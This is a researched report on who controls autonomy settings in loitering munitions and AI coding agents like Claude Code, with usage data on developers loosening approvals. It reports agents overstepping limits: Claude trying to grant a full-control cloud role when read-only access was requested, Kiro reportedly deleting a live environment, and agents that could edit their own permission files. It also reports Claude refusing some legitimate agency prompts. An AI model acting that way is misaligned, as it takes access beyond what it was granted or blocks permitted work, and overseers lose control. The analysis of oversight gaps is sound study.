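The Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, is the clearest reported case of a weapon being used with less autonomy than it is capable of. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that the Altius can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, who supervises and can intervene. In the field, however, the operator reportedly has to decide whether to attack each potential target, which puts the operator in the loop. The evidence for this is a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, not an independent inspection.

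The evidence of dormant autonomy is weaker for AeroVironment's Switchblade. Its operator designates a target, and the weapon then follows it even if it moves. Wahid Nawabi, the company's chief executive, said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today", but it may not be installed in the weapons that soldiers carry. Full autonomy would be dormant only if the targeting software were already in the weapon and a setting disabled it. If the weapon needs new software, AeroVironment could add full autonomy with an update.

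Israel Aerospace Industries began developing the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air defence radars, and built it to work without approval. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes how the weapon flies to an assigned area and searches for radio signals that match a prepared list. When it finds a match, it can home in on the source and destroy it without immediate supervision. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack and goes back to circling.

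A person still chooses the area and the signals, but may do so long before the attack, because the Harpy can stay in the air for nine hours and has a range of 200 kilometres. Its targeting process has no approval step for a commander to switch off, and so has little dormant autonomy. Bode and Watts add that it is unclear whether any military has fielded the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

Later versions give the operator more choice. The company developed a datalink that lets a person designate targets remotely. The Mini Harpy can reportedly attack a transmitting radar by itself, but it relies on human guidance when it uses its camera against a target that isn't transmitting.

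### When the link drops and returns

An operator can approve or abort a strike only while the weapon can receive instructions. Jamming may cut the radio link, so the software needs a rule for what the weapon does without it. That rule determines whether the weapon becomes more or less autonomous when it loses contact.

When a weapon loses its link to the operator, one option is to withdraw its permission to attack. It could still navigate, watch a target or fly to a designated area. Another option is to let it finish an attack that the operator has already chosen. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing the link, in which case the operator can no longer call off the strike. A third option is to let the weapon select targets by itself, as Russia's V2U reportedly can where jamming blocks radio control. An enemy jammer can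 then trigger a change that would otherwise require an operator's decision. Someone approved that possibility when writing or accepting the rule, but nobody decides again when the link fails.

When the link returns, a weapon's software may restore permission to attack too soon. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, uses the term "engineering permission state" for the actions that a weapon's software may execute without new human input. Oktenli imagines a loitering munition operating within a commander's limits when its link fails, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its sensors. The software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then a good position reading arrives, the target is briefly clear and the link returns intermittently. If the software simply reverses the earlier change, the weapon regains full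 permission as soon as one measurement crosses a threshold.

Conditions may hover around that threshold, so the weapon repeatedly gains and loses permission to attack. An enemy could exploit this with short bursts of interference, which may be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. By choosing when to jam, the enemy would influence when the weapon is allowed to fire.

Oktenli proposes that a weapon's permissions should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". A serious fault would remove permission at once. Restoring it would require good data for a sustained period, confirmation from an independent source, fresh approval from an operator or some combination of these. The restored permission would apply only to the evidence that justified it, so it would lapse if the weapon began tracking a different target. Testers would attack the recovery rule, for example with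 pulsed jamming, and plot how the weapon's permissions changed over time.

One objection is that an enemy could jam constantly to protect an area from attack. Oktenli replies that a weapon with full permission would still be jammed and would be acting on poor information. He would let the weapon keep any permission still supported by good evidence, which might include permission to attack some kinds of target that several onboard sensors can confirm. This reduces the military disadvantage but doesn't remove it, because a weapon restricted this way will still fail to attack some legitimate targets. The article is a design proposal and gives no example of a fielded weapon regaining permission too early.

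US policy requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its intended limits to stop or seek further input from an operator. A weapon with no communications link can't request that input. Work describes how the lack of a link affected LOCAAS, a small US weapon intended to find hidden missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and search an area of 62 square miles for anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they feared it would attack the wrong thing, especially over larger areas or longer searches. A datalink would have let an operator intervene, but it would also have raised the cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

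### Limits in doctrine, software and hardware

Some of the limits on these weapons exist only in doctrine, meaning military instructions and policy, as with the Army's early ban on Patriot's automatic mode. According to Just Security, some current weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Such a limit is technically the easiest to remove, because a commander can change the order and an operator can select a more autonomous mode without modifying the weapon. Training, discipline and the need for higher approval may still slow the change.

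A software limit prevents a weapon from taking certain actions. Work notes that US autonomous weapons compare what their sensors detect with a library of approved targets and don't attack anything outside it. They can also search only a limited area for a limited time. How hard these limits are to remove depends on where they are in the software. An operator may be able to enlarge the search area while planning a mission, which gives the weapon more possible targets without a change of mode. If the requirement for approval is written into the program, removing it may take new code, testing and access that only the manufacturer has. Once developed, however, the change could be installed in many weapons at little extra cost.

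Outsiders often can't tell whether software or only procedure enforces a limit on a weapon. Just Security attributes the approval step in the Altius to both "system design and standard operating procedure". An order would be enough to remove the step if only procedure requires it, but if the software enforces it, someone would have to reconfigure or rewrite the software.

Hardware limits are generally the hardest to remove, because someone has to refit or replace the weapon. CAPTOR, a US naval mine that could launch a torpedo at a submarine by itself, was anchored to the seabed and couldn't search for targets elsewhere. A Harpy that carries only a radio seeker can't find a tank that isn't transmitting, whatever its operator orders. These limits restrict where a weapon can attack and what it can find, but they don't ensure that a person approves the strike, and missing hardware can even make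 approval impossible. For example, the operator of a Harpy without a datalink couldn't choose a target after launch.

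## Who can change the setting

How hard a limit is to remove also depends on who has the authority to remove it. For a coding agent, the vendor has control first, followed sometimes by a cloud company that resells the model, then an administrator, and finally the user. People at one level may not be able to see a change made at the level above them.

### The vendor and the cloud resellers

Anthropic decides which modes Claude Code has, and so limits how autonomous it can be. It also chooses the built-in default and writes the terms of use. After a customer installs the program, Anthropic can still turn off auto mode from its own servers. Sessions that would have started in auto mode then start in Manual.

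Many companies reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Each cloud supports auto mode only with certain newer models, so a session on an older model starts in Manual. More importantly, policies that a company's administrator stores on Anthropic's servers don't reach sessions that connect through these clouds, according to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*. To cover those sessions, the company has to run its own gateway or install the policy on each computer. For example, a ban on bypass mode set in Anthropic's console covers developers who sign in to Anthropic directly, but not those who connect through Amazon.

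### What an administrator can lock

An administrator controls Claude Code through managed settings, which override the settings files of users and projects. An example configuration in Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* stops the agent from reading files that hold secrets, removes bypass mode, and makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from users and projects.

If an administrator only makes Manual the default, a developer can still pick another mode at launch or press Shift+Tab to switch during a session. To keep developers out of auto mode or bypass mode, the administrator has to disable that mode. Since 28 August, a ban on auto mode has also applied to sessions that are already running, according to *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)*, a log of Claude Code releases kept by the software company Morph. Before then, a running session kept auto mode until it ended.

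A company can store the policy on Anthropic's servers, in its own device-management system or in a file on each computer. If it uses several of these, Claude Code by default applies the highest-ranked one that contains any policy and ignores the rest without warning. Suppose a security team has banned bypass mode in a file on every laptop, and a colleague later uses Anthropic's console to set one unrelated preference. The console ranks higher, so Claude Code now ignores most of the file. Anthropic lists a few exempt settings, but the ban on bypass mode isn't among them, so the colleague could accidentally make bypass mode available again across the company. Administrators can avoid this by configuring Claude Code to merge the sources.

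The console policy can also arrive after a session has started on a new computer, because Claude Code fetches it at startup and then hourly. If that first fetch fails, the session continues without the policy unless the administrator has set the program to quit in that case. Some automated jobs, which typically run with nobody watching, never get the policy. A job that signs in with a key from Anthropic's developer console belongs to a separate organisation in Anthropic's records, so the rules in the company's main account don't apply to it.

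Anthropic calls server-managed settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary". Users can get around them without administrator rights on a computer that their organization doesn't manage. If the organization manages the computer, the operating system can protect the policy from editing.

### What the user can change, and who finds out

Within those limits, Claude Code uses the mode the user chooses at launch, or else a saved default, or else Anthropic's built-in default. A project's shared settings file overrides the user's own saved default, so a colleague who edits it can change the starting mode for everyone on the project. But Anthropic prevents the file from turning on the two most autonomous modes. Claude Code ignores project settings that select auto mode and, since 1 September 2026, those that select bypass mode.

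If a request for auto mode is rejected, Claude Code also skips the user's saved default and uses the built-in one, according to Anthropic's documentation. The built-in default is now usually auto mode, so a developer who has saved Manual can still end up in auto mode.

Only an organisation's owners can edit the console policy, and the audit log shows which account made a change and the old and new values. Developers have to consent to some changes, such as a command that will run on their computers or a weaker sandbox, and Claude Code closes if they refuse. A new starting mode isn't listed among the changes that need consent, but the status bar shows which mode is on.

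Administrators have a harder time learning what users do. A user can switch to auto mode from the keyboard without confirming the change. An administrator can have Claude Code log edits to local settings files, but a keyboard switch affects only the running session and would probably not appear in that log. *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise*, from the Japanese IT company Classmethod, reports that Anthropic's Compliance API, which supplies activity records to organisations, doesn't capture every command the agent runs or every file it touches. It recommends adding telemetry and logs from devices and the network. A company that hasn't done this may not find out that a developer has stopped approving each command.

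### How automatic review became the default

Anthropic moved auto mode from an optional preview to the usual default in about six months. The dates below come from Anthropic's release notes and announcements, Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026) and Morph's log.

| Date in 2026 | Who it affected | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Team plan users, with others to follow | Preview that users had to switch on |
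| Early June | Users on three cloud platforms | Available after setting a variable that Anthropic specified |
| July | Users on cloud platforms | Available without the variable |
| 14 August | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | Default for new Claude Code sessions |
| After 18 September | Every plan and cloud provider | Default for interactive sessions, from version 2.1.283 |
| Late October | Pro, Max and Team plans | Announced as the default in most Claude apps |

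Anthropic announced the August change a week in advance. Users who had never chosen a mode moved to auto mode automatically and saw a notice in their first session using it. Anthropic also stopped charging them for the reviewer's extra processing, which removed one reason to avoid auto mode.

Enterprise and API customers, and those who came through cloud resellers, stayed on opt-in at first so that their administrators could review the change. Anthropic expected to switch them "in the coming month", but the version that switched them came out somewhat later. On 22 October it announced a wider rollout to most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans for the following week, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before the rollout reached their organisations.

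As of the end of November 2026, Anthropic's documentation describes auto mode as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and provider. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode.

A vendor can therefore raise the autonomy of many agents without their users choosing anything. The maximum autonomy available didn't change in August, since bypass mode already allowed more, and no agent needed a new tool or password. An administrator can do the same on a smaller scale. The healthcare company Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

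Anthropic justified its decision with tests in which the automatic reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did. If those results hold in ordinary use, the change made many users safer without any action on their part. But Anthropic controlled the default and could have changed it even if the tests had gone badly.

### Military buyers and the dispute with Anthropic

Military buyers have reason to distrust this kind of control, because a supplier that can change a product remotely might do so during an operation. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of Defense (now also officially called the Department of War), issued a memorandum on AI. It required an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services. A vendor that accepts the term can't use its contract to forbid lawful military uses.

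The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history of Anthropic's dealings with the department. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the commercial product. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

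Anthropic's case on weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department, not to companies, and offered to help it switch suppliers if Anthropic was the wrong one.

The department's case was about who decides. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the military beyond what the law requires. He also stated that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, that is a serious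 practical objection, because a commander in combat may not have time to call. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage terms.

The department argues more broadly that its own people should control the limit. An official says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

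Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive government systems.

Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but noted that the department may buy from whomever it likes. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion two to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work.

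On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had still not decided on the request on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

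### Contract terms, technical locks and open weights

The restrictions Anthropic defended were promises in a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had no technical way to enforce them. Once Anthropic has delivered a Claude Gov model, it can't read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor in Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

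If a military unit broke the terms, Anthropic might never know. If it did find out, it could complain, go to court or stop supplying new models, but only after the breach. A technical lock blocks a prohibited use when someone attempts it, even if the vendor doesn't know about the attempt. For example, if an administrator disables bypass mode on a well-protected laptop, the developer using it can't enter that mode, whatever they have agreed to.

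Training can also act as a lock, because if a developer trains a model to refuse a task, the model will refuse it wherever it runs. In a mild example from the court record, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude in 2025, and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

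Huamani reports that the appeals court's majority saw a similar risk, but a deliberate one. It thought the department had good reason to fear that Anthropic would redesign Claude to refuse some national-security tasks. The California court's finding that Anthropic can't change a deployed model only partly addresses this fear, because the company still trains the next one. Testing addresses it better. The department and its cloud providers evaluate each new model before approving it, and the government didn't explain in its record why that would be inadequate. Still, a test can miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances.

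Developers of open-weight models can't lock the autonomy settings of agents built on them. They publish the trained model as a file that anyone can download and run. They can attach a licence, but they can't close a user's account or recall the copies. Users also choose or write the agent software around the model, which normally contains the permission modes, so the developer sets neither the default level of autonomy nor the maximum. Any refusals the developer trained into the model remain at first, but a user who has the file can train them out. In practice, the deployer is the first party with control over such an agent.

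### Changes by intruders and by the agent

An intruder may also be able to change a setting, since many settings are lines in a file that anyone with access to the computer or a shared project may be able to edit. Vendors can respond by having their software read sensitive settings only from places that are harder to reach. In July 2026, for example, Claude Code stopped reading the automatic reviewer's configuration from a file inside the project, according to Classmethod. This doesn't help much against an intruder who controls the user's account, because that person can usually change whatever the user can.

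An agent often runs with the user's rights, so it may be able to change the settings that limit it. Claude Code puts extra checks on the folder that holds a project's settings, but Anthropic warns that bypass mode removes the prompt for writing there. An agent run in bypass mode for an afternoon may therefore be able to change rules that still apply the next day. A policy file that only the company's administrators can edit is safer, provided the agent doesn't run with their rights.

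In the closest case that Anthropic reports from its own staff, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account. The automatic reviewer blocked the action. Claude hadn't tried to change its own mode, but an agent editing a settings file could make the same kind of mistake and grant far more power than the user requested.

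### Who takes the blame: the Kiro outage

People who control a setting tend to get the blame when something goes wrong, as with the December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the AI coding tool Kiro had caused it. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* summarises the allegation that engineers let Kiro make changes and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. The newspaper's anonymous sources at Amazon described at least two outages involving the company's AI tools, according to TechTarget. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the sources said these tools had the same permissions as human staff but didn't need the approval that human work usually requires.

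Amazon disputed both the scale and the cause. It acknowledged one brief interruption to a tool that customers in one of its 39 regions use to track their cloud spending, and said no customer had contacted it about the problem. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same outage. The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, also quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon doesn't say in its statement whether Kiro deleted the environment. Gizmodo agrees that a person could have made the same error, but objects that an AI agent made this one.

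Amazon may be right to blame the access role, but other decisions may also have contributed. It says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so either someone approved the deletion or someone had already let Kiro act without asking. The public accounts don't show which of these happened, or who gave the engineer such a broad role.

Amazon built Kiro, deployed it, managed the access roles and employed the engineer. Calling it "user error" blames the engineer, who may have controlled only the approval. Whoever assigned the role determined how much damage a bad approval could do, and managers decided whether a second person had to check changes to a live service. The same managers were reportedly pushing for 80% of developers to use AI tools every week.

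## How far users of AI agents raise the setting

Many people who can raise an agent's autonomy setting do so. Most of the evidence concerns Claude Code, because Anthropic can see which settings its users choose and how often they step in. Its figures show that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often. It is harder to establish that experience causes either difference.

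### The February 2026 study

Anthropic used software that shows researchers overall patterns, but not individual conversations, to analyse millions of interactions. To compare newer and more experienced users of Claude Code, it grouped the interactive sessions of people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions each person had already run. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, in which no action waits for a person, in about 20% of sessions. The share rose gradually with experience, to over 40% by 750 sessions.

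Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. In the study, a turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

Both figures can rise because interrupting an agent partly replaces approving its steps. In Manual mode, a programmer who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt and rarely needs to stop the agent midway. With the prompts off, interrupting is the main way to object while the agent works. Anthropic therefore sees a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the change, saying in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still let about nine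 turns in ten run without interruption.

The figures also don't show that the people who turned off the prompts are the ones who interrupt more, because each figure is a separate average over users with similar experience. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Most interruptions have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Watching an agent is also a poor substitute for approving its actions when they are quick and irreversible, since a programmer can't interrupt a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

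Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

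### The case for a deployment overhang

Anthropic bases its claim of a deployment overhang on two trends. The longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, but if model ability alone set the limit, turn length should have jumped with each new model. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

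Neither trend measures the gap directly. The 99.9th percentile describes only one turn in a thousand, and nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, so the figure may also depend on who is using the product. Better models alone could explain the internal trend, because a model that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction.

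Users may have good reasons for some of the gap. METR's five-hour estimate assumes a 50% success rate, and few people would leave an agent alone with important work at those odds. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy. Of 175 answers, 66% mentioned more reliable work and 59% asked for agents whose actions they could see, limit or undo, concerns that a change of setting wouldn't address.

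The word "overhang" can suggest that cautious users are wasting an ability they have already paid for. The Decoder notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI promote a similar idea. All three companies earn more when people hand more work to AI.

### Bypass mode and allow rules in June 2026

Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. About 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

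The 25% is a share of sessions and describes current behaviour, while the 62% is a share of people who had ever done one of two things. The 62% therefore includes someone who once stopped the prompts for a harmless test command and has since gone back to approving each action, so it can overstate how many people currently work with fewer prompts.

Many of the allow rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. Almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one if the percentages cover all users, and about half did if they cover only rule-writers.

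Users who still saw permission prompts approved 97% of them, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer approves 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But in one incident listed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Claude repeatedly deleted configuration files with `rm -rf`, and the user approved each deletion without reading the request. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands, which is more direct evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

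The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in almost 18,000 coding sessions whose developers had agreed to publish their logs. Presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of the agents' tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupted. People push back when an agent shows them something they can judge. However, users often reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous command inside a plan they liked.

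### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Public settings files confirm that many developers grant broad permissions. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from the code-sharing site GitHub and counted the commands each file let the agent run without asking.

| Command allowed | Share of files | What the agent can do without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | 29.0% | Search for files and run another command on each result |
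| `rm` | 22.2% | Delete files and folders |
| `curl` | 21.3% | Download from or upload to any web address |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Send code to a shared repository |
| `python` or `python3` | 14.5% | Run any Python script |
| `bash` | 2.6% | Open a shell and run any command |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule, so these developers used the rules almost entirely to loosen control. Some may not have realised how much they were allowing, especially with `find`, which looks as if it only searches. Claude Code suggests rules when a user keeps approving similar actions, so a broad rule may be a suggestion that someone accepted in a hurry.

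The sample is unusual because developers normally keep these files out of public repositories, and those who published them may be less careful than average. UpGuard also treats each file as one user, although a file covers one project and a developer may have several projects. But the count leaves out rules that apply to all of a user's projects, which go in a different file, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). UpGuard sells security products, so it has a reason to find the results alarming.

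Outside data on interruptions match Anthropic's less well. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. That rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, while the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. If people generally interrupted more when they handed over more work, the rate should have risen. But the researchers didn't sort users by experience or permission setting, so they can't test Anthropic's claim directly.

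Baumann and colleagues also found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken after about 46% of prompts. Counting interruptions misses this supervision. Because it comes after a turn has ended, it can help fix bad code but can't stop a harmful command. Findings differ on how often the agent stops to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude did so more often than users interrupted it, whereas Baumann and colleagues found that the agent asked in only about 3% of turns. Their users were early adopters of a logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the tool's own maker.

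Surveys suggest that full autonomy is less common than Anthropic's session data might imply. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on a late-April survey of about 1,100 developers and other professionals. Some 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making unapproved system changes.

This can be true even if a quarter of sessions start in bypass mode, because heavy users count more in session data. Suppose one programmer runs 30 sessions in a month, all in bypass mode, and nine others run 10 sessions each with approvals on. Then 25% of the sessions use bypass mode, but only 10% of the programmers do. People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are, or may not think of a few broad allow rules as "autopilot".

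Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 to see what happens when developers keep the prompts on. They found that 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Even among developers who closely checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

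Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review the remaining requests less closely, and they didn't use more safeguards. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved requests without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

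These results weaken the idea that experienced users exchange one careful form of oversight for another, but they don't refute it, since 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. All the answers are self-reported, and it can be reasonable to approve a familiar, low-risk command without much thought.

### Whether people change or different people stay

The rise from 20% to over 40% in Anthropic's study could come from some users quitting, rather than from users learning to trust the agent and changing their settings. Suppose 100 people start using Claude Code, and 20 of them approve everything automatically from the first day. Over the following months, 50 of the other 80 quit, perhaps because they find the prompts tiresome, while all 20 stay. Automatic approvers now make up 20 of the 50 remaining users, or 40%.

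The "experienced" users were also unusual. The study came out five months after the earliest possible sign-up date, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five every day. People who use a tool that heavily may have wanted more autonomy from the start. They also reached their later sessions when newer models were available, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their experience from that of improvements in the product.

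Other evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, which found that those with more AI experience would accept more autonomy, but so would those more tolerant of risk. In Wu and colleagues' own survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy people granted, while the type of work explained only 2.1%. This suggests that some people are more permissive than others whatever the task. It doesn't show whether they started out that way, and the survey excluded anyone who had stopped using agents.

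Following the same people over time would help settle the question. Anthropic can link a user's sessions, so it could report how many people who began in Manual mode later switched. Researchers elsewhere could use the permission files in public repositories. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) proposes using permission settings to compare closely supervised projects with more autonomous ones, and the files' edit history could show when a developer loosened the rules.

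Anthropic also used its figures to support its own positions, arguing in February against rules that would require a person to approve every action and using newer figures in August to support making auto mode the default. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't check them, and they describe Claude Code before the default changed. UpGuard's files also come only from Claude Code, as do about 69% of the sessions in SWE-chat. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Cursor and the command-line version of GitHub Copilot also have modes that skip all approvals, but the Claude Code figures don't show how often people use those modes.

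### Convenience and pressure

Convenience is the best-supported reason for raising the setting. Anthropic says many users create blanket allow rules for convenience, and the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and moving toward bypassing checks entirely. Users can avoid some prompts without removing the limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites an Anthropic figure that letting sandboxed commands run automatically cut prompts by 84%.

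There is less evidence on pressure. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They found that time pressure affected how closely people checked an agent, as did trust, the importance of the task and the consequences of an action. They also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

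In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half the developers said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly that they did this also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2, and it concerns accepting code, not changing a permission setting. One developer complained that the agent created more work than it saved, and added, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it."

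People under pressure to use an agent may still leave the approval prompts on, and those in a hurry may click through the prompts without changing the setting. Neither survey measured whether developers switched to a more autonomous mode as a deadline approached, or whether companies loosened their limits when a competitor did. Anthropic's usage figures don't cover this either, because they record what users selected but not their deadlines.

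## What experiments show about operators choosing automation under pressure

Few experiments have tested whether pressure, such as harder work or a louder room, makes people turn automation on. Their results suggest that extra work is often not enough. People tend to turn automation on when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and they can do worse at a hard task without losing confidence in themselves. Noise and a feeling of being overloaded have had clearer effects.

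### Automation people choose and automation they are given

Many studies of workload leave the automation on throughout and measure how closely people follow it. Patton (2023) reviews this work in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* and notes that people generally depend more on an always-on aid when the task is harder. In a typical case described by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) in *A Framework of Automation Use*, people in a flight simulation relied too heavily on an automated monitor when they also had two other tasks to do by hand, but not when monitoring was their only task.

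So busy people check automation less, but they wouldn't necessarily have switched it on themselves. Two sets of experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues show how much relying on automation can differ from choosing to use it. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one version, a computer gave its verdict before the student answered. Students erred 27% of the time when the computer was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, so they tended to follow it too readily.

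In the other version, the students gave their answers before seeing the computer's. Afterwards they chose whether a reward in cafeteria coupons would depend on their own answers or the computer's. Even among those who had learned that the computer was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. The researchers didn't vary pressure in either version, and choosing whose answers count is not quite the same as switching on a machine during a task. Still, the results suggest that studies of imposed automation shouldn't be used to predict what people will choose.

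Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, let some participants choose among four levels of automation and restricted others to a set level. This design can show whether having a choice helps people perform, but not whether pressure changes what they choose. Testing that requires giving every participant the choice and varying the pressure.

### Trust against self-confidence

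Victor Riley, of the technology company Honeywell, ran some of the earliest experiments in which people could turn automation on or off. Dzindolet and colleagues report that the students in these experiments favoured manual control even when it was clearly not the best strategy. According to Patton, Riley found that neither workload nor people's accuracy when working by hand affected the choice. Their confidence did affect it, but was a poor guide to their skill. Riley varied many things at once, so the effect of workload is hard to isolate. Another early experiment, by Harris and colleagues, also found no effect of difficulty, but it had only 10 participants.

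In a longer study, John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could run each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or automatically, and could easily switch between the two. One subsystem failed periodically. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, some people leaned towards manual control and others towards automation, and they rarely switched during a session, even after a failure.

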